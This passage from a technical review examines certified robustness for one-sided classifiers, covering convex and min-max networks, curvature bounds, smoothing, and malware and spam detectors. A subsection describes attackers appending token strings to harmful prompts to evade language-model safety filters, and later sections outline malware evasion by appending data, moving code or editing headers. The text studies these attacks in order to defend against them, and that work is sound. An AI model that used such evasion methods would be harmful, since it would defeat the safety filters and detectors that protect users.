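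The certified radius also varied with the pair of digits in the sweep over all 90 ordered pairs. Networks in this sweep trained for 10 epochs instead of the usual 60. Median radii were mostly about 10 to 20 in l1, 1 to 3 in l2 and 0.05 to 0.15 in l-infinity. Pairs that include 0 or 1 were typically easy to separate. The main experiment's pair, 3 and 8, was among the hardest, along with 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. The main experiment therefore understates the radii the method achieves on a typical pair.

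Besides 1 and 9, the digits 4 and 8 were the clearest case in which swapping the sensitive class changed the radii.

### Run times

The convex certificate takes 2 to 3 milliseconds per input. The table gives average times in seconds on one graphics card:

| Method | Digits | Malware | Clothing | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.2 | 112 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
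| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 995 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN, one radius | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| l-infinity-distance network | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

The running times of the other two kinds of smoothing are within 5% of that for Gaussian smoothing. On malware, the convex certificate is almost 40,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing. The gap would probably be ten times larger with a full smoothing certificate, which would need 100,000 noisy copies instead of the 10,000 that Pfrommer and colleagues drew.

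The α,β-CROWN times are for checking a single radius, not for finding the largest one.

On the digit task, where the Cayley and convex networks have hidden layers of the same size, the Cayley networks are three times faster. Their Lipschitz certificate needs no backward pass. On the other two tasks, the Cayley method took longer, but it used a much larger network, so the extra time is due more to the network's size and design than to the certificate.

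Certifying feature-convex networks is therefore faster than certifying with smoothing or α,β-CROWN, but Lipschitz networks are also fast to certify. Massena and colleagues used Lipschitz networks to certify pixel labels in street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds per image, about 600 times faster than smoothing. They cite an older smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per image.

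A plain-language summary by Pfrommer and colleagues lists interval bound propagation among the methods that typically take several seconds, even on small networks. However, the experiments timed α,β-CROWN, not plain interval bounds. Plain interval bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes, so they would be roughly as fast as the convex certificate.

### Was the comparison fair?

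The comparison with α,β-CROWN is the hardest to interpret. α,β-CROWN certifies an existing network, so its radii depend heavily on which network it is given. Pfrommer and colleagues limited the running time by using a small network, with a single hidden layer of 200 units, and stopping each search after 30 seconds. A small network is easier to certify but may be less accurate, which could help explain its 61.6% accuracy on cats and dogs.

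How that network was trained also affects the result. It was trained adversarially, meaning on inputs that an attack had already altered. The attacks were limited in l-infinity, even for the networks whose l1 and l2 radii appear in the comparison. Training against l1 attacks might have produced larger l1 radii. α,β-CROWN came close to the convex method in l1 even without such training, so the convex method's lead over bound propagation is uncertain.

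Two more comparisons would have been useful. The first is with networks trained by certified training, which minimizes a proven bound on the worst-case loss. This makes the bounds easier to prove than adversarial training does, because adversarial training only teaches a network to withstand particular attacks. The second is to run α,β-CROWN on the convex networks themselves. This would have measured how much the closed formula underestimates the certifiable radius on real data, which the published results don't show.

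The experiments favored smoothing in some respects. Its networks were much larger than the convex ones and trained for longer (1,200 epochs rather than 150 on cats and dogs). Pfrommer and colleagues also extrapolated its results from 10,000 noisy copies to 100,000 by assuming that the votes would split in the same proportions. If all 10,000 votes agree, the actual certified radius is 3.20σ, while the extrapolated one is 3.81σ, which is 19% larger. The published smoothing curves are therefore estimates of what a full run would certify.

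Another weakness of smoothing, which the curves don't show, is that its predictions are random. An attacker who submits the same altered file often enough will eventually get it misclassified, even if the alteration is within the certified radius, though the chance on each attempt may be tiny. A convex network gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the file doesn't help.

All the competing methods were designed to protect both classes. Pfrommer and colleagues adjusted the methods' thresholds but didn't retrain them to favour the sensitive class. The results show that a method designed for one-sided certification can beat general methods in l1, but not that convexity is the best way to exploit the one-sided setting.

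The results also don't include the variation across repeated training runs. On cats and dogs, the convex network's clean accuracy is within 3 points of all three smoothing methods, so another run might change their ranking. The roughly 100-fold gap on malware is far too large for this variation to matter.

### Replications and newer results

One group designed the convex method, chose the tasks and ran all the competing methods, so an independent replication would be valuable. It would also be fairly easy, since the code is public and the full set of experiments takes about 29 days on one graphics card. Later related work has mostly tested other things. For example, *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), from the same group, keeps the one-sided problem but uses a different certificate.

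Input-convex classifiers also provide a different one-sided guarantee for power grids. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) trains a classifier to predict whether a grid can keep operating safely when several components fail. A false negative is an unsafe state labeled safe. The truly safe states form a known polyhedron, so the classifier has no false negatives if its "safe" region fits inside that polyhedron. Because the region is convex, a convex program for each face of the polyhedron can find how far the region extends toward that face. If the region extends past any face, the method rescales the classifier until the region fits.

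This guarantee covers every input, so it is stronger than a certified radius around individual inputs. But it requires an exact description of the safe states, which nobody has for clean software. It is evidence that convex regions are generally useful for one-sided problems, but it doesn't test the radii.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, a more recent smoothing paper, reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii than earlier smoothing methods. This is a relative gain, such as from 10% to 28%. Because the noise level varies across input dimensions, the method certifies a stretched region instead of a ball. For example, with two inputs, noise multipliers of 1 and 4, and a base radius of 1, the certificate covers a change of up to 1 in the first input alone or 4 in the second alone. The largest ball inside that region still has radius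 1, and only that radius is comparable with the 2023 radii.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that HyCAS, another recent method that uses smoothing noise, has a clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2, presumably in l2, the usual norm for this kind of noise. These numbers can't be compared with the convex network's 68.0% for cats and dogs. HyCAS chooses among ten classes, many of them easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, and its certified accuracy is an average over all ten. The convex network's figures cover one sensitive class, at a threshold chosen to balance the two classes.

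A ten-class result can still give a valid lower bound for the one-sided task. If a classifier provably labels an image "cat" everywhere within a given radius, its score for "cat" stays above its score for "dog" in that ball. A two-class version that compares only these scores therefore has at least the same radius. The fraction of cats that HyCAS certifies would be a fair starting point for a comparison with the convex network, but we can't get that fraction from the average over ten classes. The two-class version would also still need its threshold balanced.

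Any newer Lipschitz network, certified training method or l1 certificate can be compared directly with the 2023 curves only if it is tested on the same pair of classes, with the same sensitive class, norm and pixel scale, and a balanced threshold. Published averages over all the classes of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet don't meet these conditions, so the newer methods would have to be rerun on the 2023 tasks.

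## Can one class be certified without a convex network?

A one-sided certificate needs a lower bound on the score around a sensitive input. A convex score has one because it never falls below its tangent plane, but without a feature map, convexity also forces class 2 into a single convex region. Other designs avoid this restriction by getting the lower bound differently, but they are usually slower, less accurate, not deterministic, or limited in the norms they can certify.

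### The lowest of several convex scores

*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, certifies scores of the form

g(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ · x + bᵢⱼ)

Each inner maximum gᵢ is convex, and the score is the lowest of them, so class 2 can be a union of separate polytopes, as described earlier. For example, with a single number as input, let

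- g₁(x) = max(x + 1, −x − 3), which is zero or less between −3 and −1
- g₂(x) = max(1 − x, x − 3), which is zero or less between 1 and 3

The classifier puts both intervals in class 2 and everything between them in class 1, which no input-convex classifier can do.

To certify an input x, we need the lowest score in a ball around it. This looks hard because the score has several dips. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi make the problem convex by letting the attacker choose a lottery instead of a single input. The attacker picks one altered input for each gᵢ, gives it a probability λᵢ, and tries to minimize the average of the resulting gᵢ values. An average is never below the smallest value in it, so the lottery can't beat the best single attack. With uᵢ standing for λᵢ times the altered input, the program for radius ε minimizes Σηᵢ subject to:

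- aᵢⱼ · uᵢ + bᵢⱼλᵢ ≤ ηᵢ for every i and j
- ‖uᵢ − λᵢx‖ ≤ ελᵢ for every i
- Σλᵢ = 1, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

If the minimum is positive, the radius is certified. Otherwise, uᵢ/λᵢ is a worst-case attack for any i with a positive probability.

In the example, take x = 0.5 and ε = 0.3. The attacker can reach inputs from 0.2 to 0.8, where g₁ is at least 1.2 and g₂ is at least 0.2. The average is lowest when all the probability is on g₂, where it equals 0.2, so the certificate holds. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can reach 1.1, where the score is −0.1.

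The proof that this program is exact assumes that the set of allowed inputs is convex and bounded, and that a related dual program has a strictly feasible point (a Slater condition). The practical form of the dual program also requires every affine function to be the largest in its group somewhere. A user can check all these conditions with additional convex programs and delete any affine function that is never the largest.

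A simpler way to get the same answer is to minimize each gᵢ over the ball separately and take the lowest result. This needs neither the Slater condition nor the check for unused functions. The paper calls a version that selects one i inefficient because i is an integer variable, but i can take only as many values as there are convex scores, and the image experiment had 15.

The convex formula also extends to these classifiers. Each gᵢ stays positive for as long as any one of its affine functions does, so a valid radius is

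r(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ · x + bᵢⱼ) / ‖aᵢⱼ‖∗

At x = 0.5 in the example, g₁ gives 1.5 and g₂ gives 0.5, and the smaller value is the exact radius. Computing the radius this way works in any norm and takes one forward pass if the dual norms are computed in advance. The result is never smaller than the Lipschitz radius. Anderson proves that the Lipschitz constant in that radius is the largest ‖aᵢⱼ‖∗, provided each affine function equals the score on some open region.

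### The price of the min-max form

Every ReLU network has a min-max form, but that form may need a very large number of affine functions. At any input, a min-max score equals one of its affine functions, so these must include every distinct affine piece of the network. The sum of 20 ReLU units from earlier has more than a million pieces.

Computing the certificate takes time polynomial in the size of the min-max form, but that form can be exponentially larger than the network. Exact certification of general ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every such network to min-max form unless P = NP. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi leave more efficient conversions to future work and train min-max classifiers directly.

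Such a classifier can fit any two finite sets that share no points, even if they are not convexly separable. It needs at most pq affine functions for p points in one class and q in the other. For the i-th class 2 point, choose one affine function per class 1 point that is positive at the class 1 point and negative at the class 2 point, and let gᵢ be the maximum of these functions. For the 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, this takes up to 25 million functions, compared with 5,000 for the convex construction.

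The image experiment separates the digits 3 and 8, with 3 as the sensitive class and perturbations bounded in the l-infinity norm. It compares the min-max classifier, which has 15 groups of 15 affine functions, with an ordinary ReLU network certified by α,β-CROWN. The ReLU network has one hidden layer of 100 units, the smallest that reached similar clean accuracy. Checking one radius for one image took 0.48 seconds for the min-max classifier and 3.67 seconds for the ReLU network, and the min-max classifier had larger certified radii.

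Both methods are exact if they run to completion, so the larger radii probably come from the classifiers and their training rather than a tighter proof. The adversarial training also differed, with attacks of up to 0.05 for the min-max classifier and 0.3 for the ReLU network. A run of 0.48 seconds is about 300 times slower than the convex formula, which takes 0.0016 seconds on the same pair of digits, though the hardware may have differed. Finding the largest radius takes several runs. The experiments include no direct comparison with a feature-convex network and no harder images.

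A second experiment shows that the certified set can be a box instead of a ball. In it, a car approaches an intersection while another car crosses. A min-max controller with 10 groups of 10 affine functions learned to brake by imitating 500 runs of a hand-written controller. The certificate proves that the min-max controller brakes in every state within a four-dimensional box of positions and speeds. The certificate is one-sided because it doesn't establish when the car may accelerate.

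### Scores that bend downwards a little

Another option is to let the score bend downwards, but only gently. Suppose its curvature is never below −m in any direction, meaning that g(x) + (m/2)‖x‖₂² is convex. The tangent-plane inequality for this convex function simplifies to

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + s · δ − (m/2)‖δ‖₂²

Here s is the gradient of g at x. A perturbation of l2 size r can lower the tangent plane by at most ‖s‖₂r, so the score stays positive as long as

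g(x) − ‖s‖₂r − (m/2)r² > 0

Solving the quadratic equation gives the certified radius:

r(x) = 2g(x) / (‖s‖₂ + √(‖s‖₂² + 2m·g(x)))

When m = 0, the square root equals ‖s‖₂ and the formula reduces to the convex radius, g(x)/‖s‖₂. The table shows how the radius shrinks as m grows, for a score of 1.5 and a slope of (1, 1):

| m | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
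| 10 | 0.42 |

A little downward curvature therefore reduces the certified radius only slightly, and it allows decision regions that convexity rules out. For example, the score cos x has curvature of at least −1, and the class 1 region around zero has class 2 on both sides. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is 0, so the certified radius is √2 ≈ 1.41, while the exact radius is π/2 ≈ 1.57.

The difficulty is proving a small value of m for a deep network. A ReLU network with any downward crease has no finite m, because its slope drops suddenly there, so the network needs smooth activations such as tanh. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the curvature layer by layer. Their bound limits how fast the slope can change in either direction. If h feeds into f, then in the l2 norm

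curvature of f(h(x)) ≤ Lip(f) · curvature(h) + curvature(f) · Lip(h)²

The first term covers changes in the slope of h, which f can magnify. The second covers changes in the slope of f as its input moves. For five layers with curvature 1 and Lipschitz constant 2, applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound of 496. If the Lipschitz constants are 1, the layer curvatures add up, giving a bound of 5. This is why Entesari and colleagues combine their method with 1-Lipschitz layers. They also add the curvature bound to the training loss and tighten the bound by considering only pairs of points that include the input being certified.

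They tested the method on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, Lipschitz-based | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Six layers, curvature-based | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
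| 1-Lipschitz layers, curvature-based | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The certificate can be quite tight at small radii. For another six-layer network, it covered 47.2% of test images at radius 0.14, and a standard attack left 48.5% correctly classified, so a better certificate could add at most 1.3 points. A Lipschitz bound sometimes gives a larger radius. For the score of 1.5 and slope of (1, 1) above, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the curvature certificate gives the larger radius only if the curvature bound is below about 1.56. Both radii are valid, so a user can take the larger.

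Like the convex formula, this certificate is deterministic and needs only a forward and a backward pass once the curvature bound is known. The formula extends to other norms, but the experiments cover only l2. Bounding curvature in both directions protects every class, which a one-sided problem doesn't require, and it shortens the radius when the score curves mostly upward. For the convex score x² − 1 at x = 2, the convex formula gives a radius of 0.75, while the two-sided curvature bound of 2 gives 0.65. A method that limited only downward curvature would suit a one-sided filter better.

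### Differences of convex networks

A network that subtracts one convex function from another can represent far more functions than a convex network can. *CDiNN* (Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy, 2021) builds such networks, whose score is f₁(x) − f₂(x), for control and other optimization problems. It cites a theorem that every twice-differentiable function can be written in this form. To show how convexity limits a network, the paper fits an input-convex network to sin(5x)/5 between −1 and 1. The true minimum is at −0.314, but the convex fit has its minimum at −0.5 and misses the second low point at the right-hand end.

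The simple certificate fails here, as it did for the convex logits, because the tangent plane of the difference can overstate the score. The ways to recover a certificate depend on f₂.

If f₂ is the maximum of K affine functions, then f₁ − f₂ is the minimum of the K scores obtained by subtracting each affine function from f₁. Each score is convex, so the problem has the same structure as the min-max classifier, and the smallest of the K convex radii is valid. A designer could use a large convex network for f₁ and a few affine functions for f₂. If f₂ is itself a deep network, K may be exponentially large.

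If f₁ is convex and f₂ is smooth with upward curvature at most m, then f₁ − f₂ has curvature at least −m, so the curvature formula applies. In the l1 norm, a user can instead replace f₁ with its tangent plane. The plane minus f₂ is concave, so its minimum over an l1 ball is at a corner, and the user can check every corner, as in the earlier l1 certificate for class 2.

The convex-concave procedure, the usual way to minimize a difference of convex functions, doesn't provide a certificate. It replaces f₂ with its tangent plane, solves the resulting convex problem, moves to the solution and repeats. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy note that each step is a linear program for their networks. But the tangent plane lies below f₂, so each program overestimates the score. On a classifier, the procedure could search for attacks, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

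### Training against the costly error

Certified methods for general networks can also favour the sensitive class during training. The 2023 comparison left out such training, so it may understate how well these methods can certify that class.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, start from a cost matrix, a table that says how harmful it is for an attacker to turn each class into each other class. They compute a lower bound on the score margin with a form of the triangle relaxation. The training loss then penalizes a low bound only for changes that carry a cost. They compared this with training that protects every class equally, using l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10:

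| Error to prevent | Uncertified inputs, equal protection | Uncertified inputs, cost-sensitive | Overall clean error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| 8 becomes any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% | 3.4%, 3.4% |
| An odd digit becomes any other digit | 14.5% | 10.0% | 3.4%, 3.3% |
| A dog becomes anything else (CIFAR-10) | 57.2% | 28.9% | 31.8%, 30.7% |

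The gains are largest when few errors matter. The odd-digit task is the closest match to a two-class filter, because half of the 90 possible changes from one digit to another count as errors, and the filter has to prevent one of two possible errors. Training reduced the uncertified share in that task by about 30%. Some of the improvement may come from labelling more inputs as the protected class, because Zhang and Evans limit the overall clean error but don't balance accuracy between classes. The results still suggest that the 2023 comparison understates what bound propagation can achieve on a one-sided task.

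This approach certifies ordinary nonconvex networks deterministically, but its training takes a lot of computation. The underlying method's computation can grow with the square of the network's size, and Zhang and Evans describe their technique as limited to "toy models and simple attack norms".

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized smoothing to handle larger networks. The ordinary smoothing radius depends on the gap between the winning class and the runner-up, but the paper's radius ignores runners-up that would do no harm. Suppose 60% of a file's noisy copies are classified as one malware family, 30% as another and 10% as clean software. Ignoring sampling error, the ordinary radius is 0.39σ, where σ is the noise level. If only a change to "clean" matters, the radius rises to 0.77σ. A filter could raise it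 further, to 1.28σ, by counting both families together as malware, which then has 90% of the votes.

With only two classes, there is no harmless runner-up to ignore, and Xin and colleagues prove that their radius then equals the ordinary one. Any gain for a two-class filter therefore has to come from training. On CIFAR-10, with one sensitive class to protect and an l2 radius of 0.5, their training raised the certified share of that class to 54.8%, compared with 27.3% for the best method that protects all classes equally, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. Giving the sensitive class more weight in ordinary noise training reached 50.6%, with overall accuracy about one point lower.

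They also tested their classifier on a two-class medical task, in which mistaking a malignant skin lesion for a benign one counts ten times as much as the reverse. It had 83.2% overall accuracy but detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for the best equal-protection method. Benign lesions are much more common in this dataset, so a classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss many malignant ones.

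Smoothing gives up the speed and certainty of the convex formula, and the method of Xin and colleagues certifies directly only in l2.

### Filters for harmful prompts

One-sided certificates also exist for filters that stop harmful requests from reaching a language model. An attacker may add a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful prompt so that the filter fails to detect it. This attacker gains nothing by making harmless prompts look harmful.

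*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check. For attacks that add tokens to the end of a prompt, it removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the procedure catches the altered prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

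The filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts is thus a lower bound on its rate under attack. This bound was 92% on 520 prompts for a filter based on the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test prompts for one based on DistilBERT, a smaller model. The proof treats the filter as a black box, so it needs no convexity, gradient or Lipschitz constant.

The procedure is slower than a single check and can raise more false alarms. Protecting against up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If each check wrongly flags a harmless prompt 1% of the time, the combined false alarm rate can be as high as 21%. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows much faster. For a 50-token prompt with up to 5 insertions, there are about 2.4 million ways to choose which tokens to erase.

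Erase-and-check replaces the norm ball with a limit on the number of added tokens, which describes this kind of attack more directly. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the harmful request instead of adding to it.

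## Do the guarantees hold against people who write spam and malware?

A malware author needs a program that still works and evades the detector. The size of the change matters only if large changes are harder to make than small ones. A norm-based certificate protects against real attackers only if the edits they can make easily are small in that norm. Easy edits to raw bytes range from small to enormous.

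### What a radius covers

When a classifier treats a file as an image, each byte becomes a number between 0 and 1. Rewriting one byte moves the file by at most 1 in l1 distance, so an l1 radius of r covers every way of rewriting fewer than r bytes. The radii in the malware experiment, roughly 5,000 to 12,000, cover even more bytes if the changes are well below 1. Replacing random bytes with random values changes each one by about a third on average, so 30,000 replacements add up to an l1 distance of about 10,000.

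Rewriting k bytes moves a file by at most √k in l2, so an l2 radius of 90 covers any rewrite of fewer than 8,100 bytes. An l-infinity radius of 0.24 covers changing every byte, but each by at most 61 of the 255 steps, so it does not cover changing even one byte from 0 to 255. This is an odd limit for programs, because numerical closeness means little in machine code. On common PC processors, for example, byte 116 means jump if two values are equal, and byte 117 means jump if they differ. The l1 radius is easier to interpret because it translates into a number of bytes.

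### Large distances at little cost

Suppose a file's bytes alternate between 0 and 255. Inserting one extra 0 at the start shifts every later byte by one place, so almost every position changes by the full range. If the full range counts as 1, the l1 distance is about 262,000 for a file of 262,144 bytes, the input size of the 2023 malware classifier. Neighbouring bytes in real files differ less, but an average difference of 10 steps out of 255 still puts the shifted file outside a radius of 10,000.

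Reordering code has a similar effect. If an attacker swaps two long blocks and corrects the jumps between them, the program behaves as before, but most positions in those blocks hold different bytes.

Appending data is even easier, since the program never has to use it. If the classifier fills the unused end of its input with zeros, each appended byte counts as one rewritten byte. A radius of 10,000 then covers fewer than 10,000 appended bytes, but an attacker can append millions.

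Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, abandon lp norms for byte sequences, in part because an lp ball contains only files of the same length and leaves out files that are even slightly misaligned with the original.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, go further and object to any limit based on the size of the change. They contrast malware with a spam email that carries a bank's logo. The spammer can alter the logo only slightly, because the recipient has to believe it is genuine. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so a large change works as well as a small one if the program still runs properly. In their view, the available transformations are what limit the attacker. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, but removing a static import (a link to an outside function that the program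 declares in advance) requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have.

The convex certificate remains valid despite this. Even when a file has a large certified radius, its author may be able to evade the detector easily with a change outside that radius.

### Features that attackers can only raise

Gimenez and colleagues propose a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. They combine it with 40 features that are hard to reduce without source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. An attacker who adds to a flagged program cannot lower its score, so the program stays flagged. This guarantee is not limited to a radius, but it depends on the judgement that attackers cannot lower any of the features.

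Making the detector monotone makes it much worse at detection. Gimenez and colleagues measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where random guessing gives 50%. With the 40 features, monotonicity lowered this area from 92.3% to 76.2% for gradient-boosted decision trees and from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network.

They then ran eight attacks on 200 detected programs. The attacks never fooled the monotone detectors and fooled the ordinary trees on only 1% of the programs. Ordinary trees trained on EMBER, a much larger standard feature set, scored 97.5%, but at least one attack succeeded on 25% of the programs. Choosing better features gave most of the protection against these attacks, and monotonicity added little except the proof of robustness.

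### Certificates that count edits

Huang and colleagues still limit the size of the change to a file, but they measure it by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Inserting one byte then counts as one edit, however many later bytes it shifts.

Their method, RS-Del, is a form of randomized smoothing. It deletes each byte of a file with a high probability, such as 99.5%, and passes what remains to MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. It repeats this thousands of times and flags the file if MalConv classifies enough of the shortened copies as malicious.

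Random deletion protects against all three kinds of edit. Compare the original file with the attacked one, and make the same random deletions in both. If the deletions happen to remove every byte that the attacker touched, the two shortened copies are identical. With r edits and deletion probability p, this happens with probability pʳ, so the share of copies that MalConv flags can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was μ and the detector needs a share of ν, the file stays flagged as long as

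μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν

For example, with 99.5% deletion and a simple majority vote, at least 97.4% of the copies must look malicious to certify 128 edits. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 138 edits.

On a public collection of Windows programs, this version had a clean accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv alone, and a median certified radius of 137 bytes. That is about 0.06% of a typical file, but small edits can defeat some existing tools. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on sample programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

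RS-Del can also favour the sensitive class. Lowering the share of copies needed to flag a file makes it harder for an attacker to get malware through and easier to turn a clean file into a false alarm:

| Share of copies needed | Median radius, malware | Median radius, clean files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 582 | 1 |

The malware radius more than quadruples, while the detector still wrongly flags 0.5% of clean files and misses about 7% of malware. Huang and colleagues kept the false alarm rate constant by making MalConv flag each shortened copy less readily. This is good evidence that, even without a convex network, a one-sided guarantee can be much stronger than a two-sided one at the same clean accuracy.

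The method is slow. An unoptimized program took 65 hours to certify 13,904 test files at 95% deletion, or about 17 seconds per file. The convex certificate took 0.003 seconds per file in the 2023 experiments, but on different hardware and with smaller inputs.

### How far real attacks go

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks against MalConv and RS-Del. The next table gives the typical edit distance of each attack and its success rate on two collections of malware. It shows only one of the two versions of the code-moving attack, the one with full access to the network.

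| Attack | Median edit distance | Success against MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Changing unused bytes in an old part of the header | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Moving code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Overwriting unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Appending parts of clean programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

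Attacks small enough for RS-Del to certify against rarely worked, even on the undefended network. Successful attacks made at least a hundred times as many edits as the median certified radius, and smoothing sometimes made the detector easier to fool. These tests used a deletion rate of 97%, which limits the radius to 22 bytes. Heavier deletion might have changed the success rates, but it would not have brought the large attacks within a certified radius.

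The convex l1 radii of 5,000 to 12,000 are closer to the size of successful attacks. They would easily cover the two header attacks, which only rewrite bytes. However, Pfrommer and colleagues measured them on the task of distinguishing one malware family from others, and a single inserted byte can move a file outside them. RS-Del's radii are much smaller but still hold when bytes are inserted.

### Certificates for one block of bytes

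A certificate can cover far more altered bytes if it assumes they are all next to each other. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts each file into equal windows, classifies each one with MalConv and takes a majority vote. With eight windows of about 256 KB each, an attacker who overwrites a block shorter than one window can affect at most two votes. If at least six windows are classified as malicious, the attacker can at best force a 4–4 tie, which still counts as malware. The certificate is deterministic because the method uses a fixed set of windows instead of random copies.

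This version was 97.8% accurate, compared with 98.6% for MalConv alone. For 40.9% of the test files, it gave the correct label with a certificate that no change to a single block of up to 255 KB could alter that label. With 24 windows, the certified share rose to 54.0%, but the certificate covered a block only about a third as long, and accuracy fell to 90.2%.

Those figures average over malware and clean files, and the vote treats both classes almost equally. A one-sided version could flag a file whenever at least two of the eight windows look malicious. Four malicious windows would then be enough for the same certificate, but there would be more false alarms.

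The guarantee's weakness is that it assumes changes are confined to a single block, an assumption that Huang and colleagues object many published attacks easily violate. The guarantee may also fail for insertions, although Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who can modify or add bytes. Inserting bytes near the start of a file shifts the data in every later window, so more than two votes may change. The count of affected windows is valid for overwriting and for adding data at the end. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a similar vote over chunks and treats insertion, including appended data, as a separate kind of attack.

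Voting over windows also helps against some attacks that its certificate doesn't cover. An attack that moves code around the file succeeded 89.5% of the time against MalConv and 1% to 42% of the time against the window-based detectors.

### Certificates for changes to features

Detectors that summarize a program as a list of features avoid the alignment problem, since a feature such as the number of sections doesn't depend on where the bytes are. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply randomized smoothing to 2,381 EMBER features. In the main description of their method, they make each noisy copy by removing 20% of the feature groups and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features. The detector takes a majority vote over 50 copies. They compute the radius with the formula for ordinary Gaussian smoothing.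 In their example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, which gives a lower limit of about 0.78 on the malicious share of the vote and an l2 radius of 0.23.

That formula requires noise on every feature, so it can give a wrong answer here. Suppose a decision tree flags a file unless its first feature is at least 0.5 but below 1. In a file where that feature is exactly 1, it stays unchanged in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%. The tree flags about 96% of the copies, so the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. But if the attacker lowers the feature to 0.999, the tree flags only about 24% of the copies, and the file passes as clean.

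The experiments do not test the radius much either. Giri and colleagues used a program that rewrites malware without changing its behaviour, but the ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. A clear difference appeared only when they also added random noise to the features. That noise resembles the noise they used to train the smoothed detector, and they did not choose it to find the worst case.

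Even a correct radius in feature space would not establish how far a real edit can move the features. An attacker who adds a large section to a program may change many features at once.

### Word counts in spam

The l1 norm suits a spam filter based on word counts better than a malware detector based on raw bytes. Adding a word changes one count by one and leaves the others unchanged, and reordering the message changes no counts. Replacing one word with another has an l1 size of 2, so a radius of 20 covers fewer than 20 additions or fewer than 10 replacements.

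The "good word" attack is still a difficulty, because a spammer can easily add hundreds of ordinary words. The filter can resist this if extra words never lower its spam score, as in a monotone detector, but then it can't treat typical business vocabulary as a sign that a message is legitimate.

Filters that read words in order need other certificates. Huang and colleagues note that a limit on the number of replaced words can be too broad for language. "He likes cats" becomes "He hates cats" with one replacement, so an opinion classifier should not give both the same label. Some earlier methods therefore allow only synonyms as replacements. A similar problem could arise in spam, where removing a single web address may leave a harmless message. Huang and colleagues' deletion method could in principle certify text, but they tested it only on malware.

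### When size does measure cost

A norm certificate is more useful when the features are numeric and the attacker loses something with every change. Nelson and colleagues argue that weighted l1 costs suit many adversarial problems. They also consider features that the attacker can change without penalty, which have weight zero, and features that the attacker must leave unchanged, which have infinite weight.

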